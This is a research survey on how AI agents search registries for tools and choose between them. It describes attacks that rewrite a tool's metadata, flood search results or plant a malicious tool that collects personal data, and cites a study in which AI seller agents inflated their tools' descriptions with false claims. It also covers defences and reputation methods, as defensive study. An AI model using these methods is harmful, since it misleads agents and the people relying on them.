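The leading labs have built search over large tool collections into their products. In Anthropic's version, the model writes either a plain-language query, which BM25 scores, or a regular expression (a pattern that matches particular strings of text). Both kinds of search cover the names and descriptions of tools and their parameters. Developers who prefer embeddings can supply their own search. The model can search again if the first results don't help, which the models in the DynamicMCPBench test could not do.

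Anthropic now turns tool search on by default in its software kit for building agents, with a few exceptions for older models and some cloud platforms. It advises loading all tools at once when there are fewer than about ten, because each search adds a round trip. In Anthropic's 2025 example with more than 50 tools, search cut the context used at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. Anthropic says in its current documentation that accuracy stays high across thousands of tools, but gives no figures there to update the accuracy gains it measured for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 in 2025.

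Arcade, a company that sells tools for agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject, got weaker results with Anthropic's search. Arcade loaded about 4,000 tools and tested the search on 25 tasks. The right tool appeared in the results for 16 tasks with BM25 and 14 with regular expressions. The search found the tools for creating a calendar event and a GitHub issue but missed some other very common ones. With only 25 tasks, the true rate for BM25 could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 80%. Even at 80%, one task in five would lack the tool it needs unless the model searched again.

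OpenAI released GPT-5.4 with tool search on 5 March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). In OpenAI's test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected, tool search reduced total token use by 47% and left accuracy unchanged (*Introducing GPT-5.4*). After the launch, a developer requested the same feature for Google's Gemini API, which did not have it at the time (*Feature Request*, GitHub).

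Anthropic measured a gain in accuracy, OpenAI measured no change, and Kamiński and colleagues found that MiniMax did worse with a short list of eight tools than with all 1,168. The tests differ too much to compare directly, but the results probably depend largely on how badly a model performs when shown every tool. If newer models keep getting better at handling full lists, the main remaining reasons for search are cost and catalogues too large to show at all.

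These features normally search a list that the developer has supplied. OpenAI's also has a mode in which the developer's own software does the lookup and can return tools that were not in the original request. That software could query a public registry, in which case the importer's assistant would be choosing among strangers' tools through an ordinary product feature. The search does not check whether a tool can be trusted. OpenAI treats this as an advanced use and tells developers to check the returned definitions and expose only trusted tools.

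### What the descriptions leave out

A description can match a request perfectly when the service behind it is down. Kamiński and colleagues repeated recorded calls to servers they had used successfully. Of these, 938 completed and 320 failed for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. They retried only once, so some of the servers may have had a temporary fault. A search engine that works from text would still rate all of these servers as highly as before. It also couldn't detect that many packages in the official MCP registry never start.

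Descriptions are often poor even when the tool works. Hasan and colleagues, whom Kamiński and colleagues cite, found at least one quality problem in 97% of MCP tool descriptions. An agent can pass over a good tool with a vague description and choose a worse one with a clear description, so publishers have some control over which tools agents choose. Anthropic recommends that descriptions include common keywords and the words people use to describe their tasks. This is sensible advice for a developer who wants a model to find the right function in the firm's own collection, but in a public registry it works just as well for a publisher whose tool doesn't do what its description says.

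If a service's description falsely states that it pays Polish invoices, BM25 will still match the keywords, the description's embedding will still be close to the request's, and a reranker that compares the two texts in more detail will probably move the service up the list.

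## Manipulating names and descriptions to get a tool chosen

A publisher can try several flattering or false descriptions of a tool, see which one gets the tool chosen most often, and keep that one. Website owners have long adjusted their pages in the same way to rank higher in search engines.

A publisher may want its tool to reach the short list that a search returns, which depends mostly on how closely the tool's text matches the request. It may also want the model to pick its tool from that list, which depends on how the tool's description compares with the others. Most ambitiously, it may try to fill the whole list with its own tools, so that the importer's assistant never sees tools from honest publishers.

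### Preferences among equivalent tools

Models favour some tools over others even when the tools do the same job and nobody is trying to manipulate the choice. *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable web services, such as weather forecasts, with 100 requests per group. It rotated each list so that every service appeared in every position equally often. A model without preferences would choose each service 20% of the time. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's choices were as uneven as if it had chosen one service 57% of the time and each of the others 11%. DeepSeek-V3.2 depended more on position, as if it had chosen from one place in the list 70% of the time.

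Five of the seven models tended to favour the same services, so a favoured provider gains business from most agents at once. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a service's description matched the request in meaning. Publishers can change their descriptions, but they have less control over training data. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave a small Qwen model extra training on text about one service, its preference for that provider grew. A well-known provider may therefore have an advantage that a newcomer can't match by rewriting its description.

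Those models all date from 2025 or earlier. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) ran similar tests on two small 2026 models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. Each request came with two tool listings, and Wang added uncheckable praise, such as superlatives and endorsements, to one. Praise raised the share of trials in which nano picked that tool from 53% to 96%, and mini's share from 47% to 90%. A checkable specification raised nano's share by only 28 points. When the two listings were identical, both models picked the first about 86% of the time. In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first only 21% of the time, so being listed first helps with some models and hurts with others.

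Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, even when the tool was praised. But nano picked a tool whose numeric limit was too small for the task in 51% of trials with praise, compared with 16% without. On this evidence, the importer's assistant would probably reject a highly praised service that can't pay into Polish accounts, but it might accept one with a transfer limit of 1,000 zł for the 4,250 zł invoice.

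### Tuning a tool so that models pick it

*ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automated the trial and error. It assumes that a publisher can see its rivals' descriptions, its own usage figures and a sample of users' requests, and can change its tool's name and description but not the tool's parameters. A language model proposes new wording, measures how many of 100 requests the tool is chosen for, and uses the result in its next attempt, up to ten times.

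The tuned tool competed with four equivalents, so an even split would have given it 20% of selections. Its share rose to 82% with DeepSeek's chat model and 74% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 34% with Llama 3.1 8B. These figures are slightly inflated because each is the best of several attempts, measured on the same requests that guided the tuning. Without any requests or rival descriptions to study, the method still achieved a share of about 60%, compared with about 80% with full information.

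The six models in this test are now old, and most were so easy to influence that tuning was unnecessary. A fixed piece of promotional text, added to every description, did better than the tuned wording on five of the six. With Grok 3 Mini, the fixed text won 90% of requests. Models also chose two tools at very different rates when the only difference was that one name ended in 1 and the other in 2.

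Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, used a similar search to promote a malicious tool that asks for personal data. The search produced valid names, descriptions and parameters that look harmless and contain no instructions to the agent. In ten simulated workplaces, such as a finance department and a clinic, agents called the malicious tool 81% of the time when they ran on GPT-4o-mini and about 95% of the time on three open models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5). The agents still completed most of their original tasks, so a user would have little reason to notice the attack, and a successful attack did not necessarily replace a call to a legitimate tool.

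The 81% to 95% range applies only to an attacker who knows the agent's field and the tools it already has. Without that knowledge, success rates ranged from 23% on GPT-4o-mini to 83% on Gemma. Someone who publishes a fake invoice service would know much of this, because the same registry lists the rival services. All four models are from 2025 or earlier.

### Reaching the list and winning the choice

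In the two studies above, the manipulated tool was already among the model's options. In a large registry, a search system must first retrieve it. In *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025) designed an attack called ToolHijacker to get a single tool both retrieved and chosen. They assumed that the attacker can't see the users' requests, the search system, the model or the other tools. The attacker instead builds an imitation of the whole process, with made-up requests and tools, and uses it to refine the tool's description.

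One part of the description resembles the requests, so that the search retrieves the tool, and the other is written to make the model pick it. Shi and colleagues tested the parts separately on one task with GPT-4o. With only the first part, the search retrieved the tool every time, but the model picked it only 5% of the time. With only the second part, the search retrieved the tool 65% of the time and the model picked it 63% of the time overall, so the model nearly always picked the tool when it was retrieved. With both parts, the model picked it 99% of the time.

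In the main test, the researchers added one malicious tool to a library of 9,650 and used 700 requests covering seven tasks. The tool was among the five retrieved for at least 95% of requests. GPT-4o picked it about 85% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku, the most resistant of the eight models, picked it at least 70% of the time. A registry that uses the sample queries in ARD entries would make it easier to get a malicious tool retrieved, because publishers would be supplying text that resembles requests.

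The eight models that ToolHijacker targeted, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are all old. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) tried the 2025 attacks on newer models and added their own attack, which makes a malicious tool's description read like an honest competitor's. They tuned each attack that needs tuning on Llama 3.3 70B, then tested it on other models. The agent chose from ten tools, including the honest competitor. The table gives the percentage of requests for which the agent picked the malicious tool, on two sets of tasks.

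| Attack | GPT-5 (2025) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ToolHijacker | 81 and 89 | 72 and 62 |
| Attractive Metadata Attack | 67 and 64 | 74 and 51 |
| Dai and colleagues' attack | 92 and 90 | 75 and 75 |

GPT-5 was no safer than the older Llama model, on which ToolHijacker had succeeded 75% and 83% of the time. Lengthening the list from 10 tools to 20 helped a little, reducing the new attack's success rate on Llama from about 88% to 80%. Neither newer model is among the strongest of December 2026, so we can't tell from these results how well the best current models resist such attacks.

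Asking the owner to read each description before approving it would probably not help much. Dai and colleagues had people rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description averaged 4.03, and the one written by the new attack averaged 4.00.

### Crowding honest tools out

*ToolFlood* (Jawad and Brunel, 2026) showed how an attacker can keep every legitimate tool off the list by publishing many tools of its own. The attacker has a language model write thousands of tool descriptions for one kind of task. It then keeps a small set so that, for almost any wording of the request, at least five of its descriptions match the request's meaning more closely than any legitimate tool's description does.

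In a catalogue of 11,759 tools, the attack required an average of 145 fake tools per task, or about 1.2% of the catalogue. For 91% of new requests, all five retrieved tools belonged to the attacker. The choice of model then made almost no difference, as GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini all picked a fake tool about 95% of the time.

The results are less certain with fewer fakes. Jawad and Brunel report in one comparison that 30 fakes filled the list for 84% of requests, but their task-by-task results with the same number of fakes average about 41%. When the attacker planned for a list of five tools but the agent retrieved ten, the share of requests with no legitimate tool in the list fell from 82% to 52%.

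The attack requires publishing many entries cheaply, which is realistic in open registries. According to Jawad and Brunel, a publisher in the official MCP registry needs only a free GitHub account or an inexpensive domain. By Afsar's count, that registry was already gaining about 195 servers a day in the summer of 2026, so 145 more might not have stood out.

Persuasion can win as many choices as flooding. Jawad and Brunel tested three attacks in a small catalogue, giving each ten fake tools, and GPT-4o picked an attacker's tool 75% to 77% of the time under each. But ToolFlood, the flooding attack, left the model no honest tool to choose for 76% of requests, compared with 45% for the Attractive Metadata Attack and 28% for ToolTweak, which both use persuasion. Safeguards that help the model choose better are useless for those requests.

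### When every seller tunes its description

Competition can produce misleading descriptions without an attacker. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built two markets, each with ten real tools that advertise data from Amazon or Instagram. They first ran every tool on 30 products or accounts to learn which of 360 questions each tool could answer. The buyers were Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 and Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol. Each tool's seller was also an AI agent, which could rewrite the tool's description every round. Its only instruction was to get the tool selected more often.

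The sellers ran on five models, and with all five the descriptions listed more and more kinds of data over time, including some the tools usually failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration was mild and buyers got answers about as often as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the final Amazon descriptions made an average of 4.7 claims that contradicted the sellers' own evidence, compared with at most 0.8 for the other models. The Gemini sellers copied one another until buyers could no longer tell the tools apart and chose by list position. On Amazon, the share of questions answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% from choosing at random. On Instagram, it fell from 77% to 40%.

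These are the strongest buyer models in any of the tests described here, but they did no better, because the descriptions no longer contained the information they needed. The market was harder for buyers than a real one in some respects. They saw no publisher names or usage counts, and they began each question with no memory of earlier failures.

Honest sellers also have a reason to add praise to their tools' descriptions. Wang calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each provider gains by adding praise whatever the others do, but if all of them add it, their shares return to where they started. By Wang's estimate for a registry with two tools, praise is worth adding unless the effort outweighs the value of 82% to 92% of a provider's fair share of traffic, and writing a few adjectives takes almost no effort. Having a better product was not enough protection, since the most capable tool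 lost at least ten percentage points of market share in seven of Tang and colleagues' ten combinations of seller model and platform.

### What the defences stop

One response to persuasive wording is to remove it. Sneh and colleagues had each agent's model rewrite all descriptions in neutral language before choosing a tool. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the model chose the promoted tool.

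| | DeepSeek | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-OSS | Grok 3 Mini | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description | 20 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tuned by ToolTweak | 82 | 49 | 74 | 51 | 34 | 46 |
| Tuned, then rewritten | 49 | 30 | 63 | 33 | 27 | 34 |
| Tuned to survive rewriting | 60 | 38 | 68 | 45 | 34 | 47 |

Rewriting was much better at removing the fixed promotional text, which dropped from 89% to 23% with Grok. It was weaker against tuned descriptions, and when the attacker tuned them to survive rewriting, the benefit disappeared for Llama and Qwen. The defence doesn't change tool names, which also influence the choice. It also requires running each description through a model an extra time, and it makes the wording of false claims neutral without correcting them.

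Filters look for unnatural text, often by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly. Shi and colleagues ran four filter tests, each on seven ToolHijacker descriptions, checking both whole descriptions and short stretches of text. No test caught more than three of the seven. In the large library, the filter that checked short stretches caught none or two, depending on the version of the attack, and wrongly flagged 3% of legitimate tools, or about 290. ToolTweak's descriptions were on average more predictable than legitimate ones, so a stricter filter would mainly remove legitimate tools with unusual descriptions.

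Searching for hidden instructions can't catch manipulated descriptions that contain none. Dai and colleagues' detector, a language model, flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's descriptions because they contained obvious commands to choose the tool. It flagged none from the Attractive Metadata Attack or from Dai and colleagues' own attack. Models trained to ignore instructions in outside text still picked ToolHijacker's tool at least 87% of the time.

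Warnings to the agent have had mixed results. Mo and colleagues added a rule telling agents to reject suspicious tools. It lowered their attack's success rate by less than 7 percentage points when the attacker knew the agent's field, and by 6 to 22 points when the attacker didn't. In Wang's exploratory tests, a general warning about commercial partners affected one of five models. Labeling the promoted tool "Sponsored" reduced its share of selections by 26 to 34 points for four of them. However, a registry can add this label only if it knows who is paying.

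Wang got better results by changing the format. When a tool's limits were listed in separate fields with no sales text, nano picked the tool that could do the job 88% of the time, up from 49% when the limits were in prose next to praise for the weaker tool. With the sales text beside the fields, it picked the right tool 75% of the time. A registry would also have to verify the fields, since a false number in a field looks as reliable as a true one.

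Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering out irrelevant tools and then choosing at random among the rest. This greatly reduced bias in their tests and still covered most tasks. It treats equivalent providers more fairly, but it picks a poor service as often as a good one, and a publisher that lists the same tool four times gets four chances to be picked.

Choosing at random also can't help if every tool on the list is fake. Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against flooding. They used 100 fake tools per task, and GPT-4o chose from a list of five tools.

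| Defence | Agent picks a fake tool (%) | No honest tool on the list (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 89.4 |
| Filter for hidden instructions | 84.8 | 89.4 |
| Keywords combined with embeddings | 84.2 | 85.6 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 83.6 | 74.6 |
| Favouring variety in the list | 74.6 | 40.2 |
| Including reputation in the ranking | 68.8 | 56.2 |
| At most two tools per publisher | 41.4 | 0.0 |

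The first column can be lower than the second because GPT-4o sometimes called no tool, which avoids the fake but leaves the task undone. Favouring variety often put legitimate tools back on the list, but the model still usually picked a fake. Favouring variety can also remove good matches. For a request to identify disposable email addresses, it removed two legitimate tools for that purpose because they resembled one already on the list.

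The limit of two tools per publisher worked best, but all the fake tools in that test came from one account. An attacker with three accounts could fill a list of five again, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well the registry stops one party from posing as several publishers.

Of the six defences, only reputation used evidence about how tools had behaved. Jawad and Brunel assigned every honest tool a score of 1 and every fake 0.3, which assumes that the reputation system already works. An honest newcomer with a low score would drop in the ranking along with the fakes. Tang and colleagues identified the weak tools in their markets without this assumption, but they had to run each tool 30 times.

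## Ranking candidates by measured performance

An agent or registry can rank candidates by how they perform instead of how they are described. It can give each one a small test task, called a probe, before relying on it, or keep a record of how earlier jobs turned out. Both methods take more time and money than reading descriptions, so their value depends on how badly descriptions predict performance even when publishers are honest.

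### How well descriptions predict performance

*AgentSearchBench* (Wu, Mammadli and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 9,759 real agents from the GPT Store, Google Cloud Marketplace and the agent.ai platform. The researchers could run 7,867 of them. They used a language model to write 2,952 concrete tasks, such as outlining a particular article, and 259 high-level descriptions, such as monitoring and comparing news sources. Each high-level description came with about ten concrete tasks for testing agents against it.

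For each concrete task, the researchers ran the 20 agents whose text matched it best, for a total of 66,740 runs. A language model scored every answer from 1 to 5, and an agent counted as relevant to a task if its answer scored at least 4. Human raters agreed with these labels in 97% of a sample of 500 runs.

Wu and colleagues then tried 13 search methods on the whole collection. The table shows the results for four of them when each returns 20 agents, with NDCG scored out of 100. A list covers a job if it includes at least one relevant agent for every part of the job.

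| Search method | NDCG, concrete tasks | Jobs covered (%) | NDCG, high-level tasks | Jobs covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 22.7 | 51.4 | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| BGE-Large (general embeddings) | 26.1 | 52.5 | 16.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen-Embedding 8B | 21.4 | 48.3 | 16.5 | 2.4 |
| ToolRet (trained to find tools) | 28.9 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 3.4 |

The best method's top result was relevant for about 38% of concrete tasks and 23% of high-level ones. The paper labels these figures as scores for the top five results, but each of the 13 methods has an NDCG score equal to its precision, which is expected when only one result is scored and very unlikely when five are.

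The low overall scores are more reliable than the comparisons between methods. BM25, BGE-Large and ToolRet together selected the 20 agents that ran on each task, and a capable agent outside that group generally counted as irrelevant. This favours those three methods and misses good agents with poor descriptions.

Wu and colleagues gave rerankers the 20 agents that had performed best on each task and measured how close their top five came to an ideal ranking, which would score 100. A random order scored 51.0 on concrete tasks and 48.3 on high-level ones. The best reranker, GPT-5.2, scored 64.6 and 64.7, so reading the descriptions closed only about 30% of the gap between random and perfect. One small reranker did worse than random on concrete tasks.

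### Testing candidates before choosing

Wu and colleagues also tested probing, in which a language model wrote test questions, the candidates answered them, and a model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The rerankers then used these scores along with the descriptions. The table gives NDCG for the top five results on 100 high-level tasks.

| Reranker | Without probes | With probes | Relative change |
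|---|---|---|---|
| BGE Reranker v2 | 57.93 | 58.16 | +0.40% |
| Tool-Rank 8B | 60.82 | 61.71 | +1.46% |
| Qwen Reranker 4B | 60.96 | 61.91 | +1.56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.25 | 59.60 | −2.69% |

These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that such signals can "substantially improve ranking quality". The gains are all under one point, the strongest reranker got worse, and with only 100 tasks, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

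Probing may still work better in other settings, because the candidates in the reranking tests were already the best performers and differed little. Wu and colleagues also found that probes helped most when the candidates' answers varied. If the importer's assistant asks five services whether they can read Polish invoices, all five will probably say yes. An invoice for 4 250,00 zł is a better test because some of them may read the amount as 425,000.

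Yuan, Pahwa and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Composition of Agents*, got much larger gains on a list that included useless candidates. Their system breaks a job into skills, writes test questions for each skill and tries candidates in a sandbox, an isolated environment. A model labels each candidate as helpful, making no difference or broken. The system adds a candidate only if its usefulness per dollar exceeds a threshold, which rises as the budget runs down.

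In a test with 117 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, with simulated tools, probing candidates with trial tasks raised the success rate from 37% to 87%. Most of the agents were distractors that the researchers had given descriptions like those of the real agents but not the tools to do the work. Search based on descriptions often picked these distractors, but a single trial was enough to identify them. The result probably overstates how much probing would help on a list of working services, but Afsar's finding that many registry packages never start suggests that real lists also contain many useless entries.

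The trials took 10 to 30 minutes, which is reasonable before choosing a service for weekly use but excessive for a single invoice. Probes can also have side effects. The judge in Yuan and colleagues' system rejects a tool that might harm its surroundings, but only after the tool has run. The importer's assistant can safely test whether a service reads invoices by sending a made-up one. To test whether the service pays them, the assistant has to send real money or use a test mode that may not work like the live service.

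A dishonest operator can also make a service behave well when a request looks like a test, such as when a customer with no history submits an invoice for a tiny sum from an unknown supplier. Passing a test is therefore better evidence of the service's competence than of its operator's honesty.

### Estimating a success rate

Once the assistant starts using a service, every job adds evidence about its performance without separate testing. Suppose service A has paid 95 of 100 invoices correctly and service B has paid 10 of 10. B ranks first by raw percentage, but ten jobs are too few to show that it never fails.

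One standard correction starts from a uniform prior, the assumption that before any jobs, every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After s successes in n jobs, the estimated success rate is:

```
estimate = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

A:  (95 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 0.941
B:  (10 + 1) / (10 + 2)  = 0.917
```

A now ranks first. A service with no record gets 0.5, and one success raises this to 0.667.

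The estimate is the average of a beta distribution, which describes how likely each possible success rate is, given the record. The distribution is Beta(96, 6) for A and Beta(11, 1) for B. B's is much wider, and the two overlap so much that there is a 47% chance that B is the better service. An assistant that always chose A would collect no more data on B, so it would never find out whether B is better.

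### Trying out less familiar candidates

Using the candidate with the best record is called exploitation, and trying others to learn more about them is called exploration. Without exploration, an agent can settle permanently on a worse candidate. Suppose one candidate succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, and the agent tries each once. There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that the better one fails and the worse one succeeds. If the agent then always picks the higher average, it will never return to the better candidate, whose average stays at zero.

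Language models make a similar mistake when they choose for themselves. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model the same choice between 60% and 50%, for 50 rounds at a time. The models could see the full record, but they often settled on one candidate within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one. In another test, with four models of different abilities, GPT-5 consulted the small Qwen model in 294 of 297 interactions. Telling models to balance exploration and exploitation didn't fix this, and in some tests they did worse than random choice.

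These models date from 2025 or earlier, but the remedy takes little effort with any model. Ordinary software can keep the record and choose the candidate using a bandit method such as Thompson sampling. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the steps of Thompson sampling for jobs that either succeed or fail. The software draws a random success rate from each candidate's distribution, picks the candidate with the highest draw and updates that candidate's record with the result.

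Suppose a new service, C, joins A and B for one round. C's distribution is uniform, so its draw is a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.41. For B, the software can take the 11th root of such a random number; if that number is 0.64, the draw is 0.96. A's draw requires a longer calculation, which might give 0.93.

| Service | Record | Distribution | Estimate | Draw | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
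| A | 95 of 100 | Beta(96, 6) | 0.941 | 0.93 | 50% |
| B | 10 of 10 | Beta(11, 1) | 0.917 | 0.96 | 46% |
| C | None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.500 | 0.41 | 4% |

B has the highest draw, so it gets the invoice. If it pays correctly, its distribution becomes Beta(12, 1) and its estimate rises to 0.923. If it fails, its distribution becomes Beta(11, 2) and its estimate falls to 0.846. As records grow, the distributions narrow and the method settles on the better service.

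Upper confidence bound (UCB) methods explore by adding a bonus to the score of any candidate with a short record. In *DRF*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a UCB method to pick three agents from groups of 6 to 18 for programming problems. Their system solved 84% to 93% of the problems, compared with 80% to 88% for DyLAN, an earlier system. However, they created weak agents by telling a capable model to answer badly, and such agents are probably easier to identify than ones that fail only occasionally.

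### Services without a record

In the example above, C gets an invoice about once in 24 rounds. If its first job fails, its chance of getting an invoice in a given round drops to about one in 430, assuming the other records stay the same. A temporary fault on the first day could therefore exclude a good newcomer almost permanently.

An open registry creates the opposite problem, in which too many invoices go to untested services. With 20 untested services instead of one, Thompson sampling would send about 52% of invoices to services with no record, even though A and B both work well. An attacker who can easily publish many entries would get many of those invoices. The uniform prior sets an unknown service's expected success rate at 50%, which is too high here. A better prior would reflect how often unknown services in that registry work.

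*CADMAS-CTX* (Qiao, 2026) uses a more cautious method, which subtracts half a standard deviation from each estimate. A would then score 0.930, B 0.878 and C 0.356. In a simulation with unfamiliar tasks, Thompson sampling chose the wrong agent 4.5% of the time and the cautious method never did. With 20 agents, the error rates were 12.8% and less than 1.5%. But Qiao set up the simulation so that the familiar generalist was the best choice for those tasks. If C were the best service, the cautious method would never reveal it.

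The right amount of exploration depends on how much harm a failure would do. The assistant could reasonably use Thompson sampling to choose a source of exchange rates, since it can check the answer against another source. For payments, it should try newcomers only on small invoices. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating agents, recommends a similar calculation that combines the uncertainty about each candidate with its cost and the user's priorities.

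A newcomer's starting score can also come from other information. *RouteProfile* (2026) describes profiles of new language models based on public information. *RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) gives each tool a starting score based on how well its name matches its description, which platform it comes from and how long its description and tags are. Publishers control most of these factors, so a dishonest publisher could raise the score without improving the tool. Chen and Liao have not yet tested this part of their method on new tools.

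### Different kinds of task

A good record on one kind of task may mean little for another. Qiao tested two 2024 models on 200 programming problems. GPT-4o solved slightly more of the easy ones than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (91.2% against 89.5%) but far fewer of the hard ones (38.0% against 56.5%). If 95% of an agent's past problems had been easy, GPT-4o would have the better overall record (88.5% against 87.9%), and the agent would pick the wrong model for a hard problem if it chose by that record.

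Qiao's system keeps a separate record for each combination of skill, difficulty and a few other features. On GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, a team of GPT-4o agents solved 44.2% of tasks with these separate records and 38.1% with one record per skill. The system received the correct difficulty label for every task, but a real assistant would have to guess the difficulty.

Keeping separate records also leaves fewer jobs in each. Qiao's scheme has 12 categories for each skill, so 100 jobs spread evenly would leave about eight per category, too few for a precise estimate. In practice, most tasks fell into three or four categories, and the scheme could use a little evidence from a similar category when one was empty. The importer might do well with just two records per service, one for ordinary invoices and one for unusual ones such as credit notes.

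### Deciding whether a job succeeded

All these methods require a measure of whether each job succeeded. Chen and Liao's system counts any call that finishes without an error or timeout as a success. This identifies services that are down, but a payment to the wrong account still counts as a success.

In AgentSearchBench, a language model's judgments of answers agreed closely with those of human raters, which suggests that a model can judge tasks whose result is visible in the reply, such as a summary. This agreement is much less reassuring for payments, because a model that sees only a confirmation message can't tell whether the supplier received the money.

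Another option is to give several agents the same task and treat the majority's answer as correct. *Symphony-Coord* (2026), which uses a bandit method to choose among agents, warns that this can reinforce wrong answers when the agents share a bias. For example, if three services all misread Polish number formats in the same way, their wrong answer would be treated as correct.

The importer's assistant can get better evidence by comparing the bank statement with the original invoice, and the supplier will complain if the money doesn't arrive. This evidence may come days later, so the assistant should leave the job out of the record until then.

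### When a component changes

Service A's 95 successes may come from a version that no longer exists. Its operator can switch to a cheaper model or change the code without telling anyone, and a long record makes the estimate slow to reflect the change. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes two forms of Thompson sampling that adapt to such changes. One gradually reduces the weight of old results, and the other uses only the most recent ones. *AnyAct* (2026) tracks a tool's recent success rate and its current run of failures, so a tool that suddenly breaks falls quickly in the ranking but can rise again.

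Chen and Liao's system reduces the weight of a tool's past results by 5% each time it uses the tool. At that rate, a result counts for half as much after about 14 uses, and even a long record has at most the weight of about 20 recent results. This lets the system detect changes in a tool's performance sooner, but makes its estimates less precise.

The system was tested on 5,172 tools in a simulated outage that disabled 30% of a group of the tools needed for the test. It chose disabled tools 2.9% of the time, compared with 86.2% for an older retrieval method. Without feedback, the system chose disabled tools 19.4% of the time, so most of the improvement came from better text matching and starting scores.

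Much simpler methods did about as well. Permanently excluding any tool after one failure reduced the rate to 1.9%, though slightly fewer tasks succeeded (80.2% against 82.1%). Trying up to three tools per task, without keeping any record, succeeded 82.9% of the time. The simulated outages never ended, so they could not reveal the main weakness of permanent exclusion, that a repaired tool is never used again.

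A registry can also repeat its tests on a schedule. The system in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* retests any published agent whose last evaluation is more than seven days old and marks it as deprecated if it fails. This limits how long a decline can go unnoticed, but an agent that changes the day after a test can stay listed for another week.

A service could still earn a good record in order to exploit it later. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulation in which seller agents are asked whether they would sell poor goods in the final round, when their reputation no longer matters. A payment service could handle fifty small invoices correctly and then steal the payment for a large one. Its success rate would still be 98%, because a simple record counts every job equally. The assistant could weight results by value, or refuse to send a service an invoice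 much larger than any it has already paid.

The importer also has too few invoices to measure performance quickly. At four Polish invoices a month, it would need more than two years to collect 100 results for a single service, and the service might well change in that time. Large companies and registries can collect results much faster, so a small firm has a strong reason to use scores reported by others, even though it can't check them as easily as its own bank statement.

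## Reputation scores shared between strangers

If fifty firms each had four Polish invoices a month, as the importer does, and pooled their reports on one payment service, they would have a hundred results in about two weeks. A registry can turn these reports into a reputation, a score based on what other parties say about a component's past behaviour. But the importer's assistant has to trust the results that the other forty-nine firms report, and some of those firms may not exist.

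*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions that a shared score must meet before an agent can rely on it. The reports must measure the same thing on the same scale, since the average of a response time and a star rating is meaningless. A few dishonest reports must not change the score much. Each report must come from a real transaction between the reviewer and the service. Faking the score must cost more than the faker can gain from it. The last three conditions are hard to meet when one party can pose as many reviewers, which is called a Sybil attack.

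### Why newcomers get a worse deal

In an open registry, a service with a bad reputation can register again under a new name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the harm this does to everyone else. In each round of the model, players meet a random stranger and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the players. Everyone can see the full record of every name.

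If players can't change their names, nearly all of them cooperate, because others punish a cheat in the next round. If new names are free, a cheat can escape punishment by coming back as a newcomer. The remedy is to make being a newcomer unpleasant. Established players cheat newcomers some of the time, and newcomers put up with it until they have a record of their own. The average payoff per round is then about:

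```
1 − α / (2 − α)

α = 0.1:  1 − 0.1/1.9 = 0.947
```

When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings, and the group loses about 5% of what full cooperation would earn. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where a few players make mistakes or are malicious. Free names therefore cause some distrust of new services, which a better scoring formula won't remove. A new invoice service might have to charge less or accept only small jobs at first.

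The real loss is probably higher than 5%, because Friedman and Resnick assumed that the public record is accurate and deliberately left out false reports.

One proposed remedy is for an intermediary to certify a single pseudonym per person in each market. It would use a cryptographic method that lets it sign a pseudonym without seeing it, so it would know that someone had received a pseudonym but not which one. For agents, the intermediary would have to certify one pseudonym per owner, since an owner can create any number of agents. A determined fraudster could still get several pseudonyms by setting up several companies.

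### Giving trusted reviewers more weight

Another approach is to weight each report by the reviewer's own standing. EigenTrust, a 2003 method designed for file-sharing networks, does this for a whole network at once. Each member divides its trust among the members that have served it well, in shares that add up to 1. A member's score is then the sum of the shares it receives, each multiplied by the score of the member that gave it. Since every score depends on other scores, the system repeats the calculation until the numbers settle. In each round, it also gives a fixed fraction a of all trust to members chosen in advance:

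```
score of j = (1 − a) × sum of (score of i × share that i gives j)
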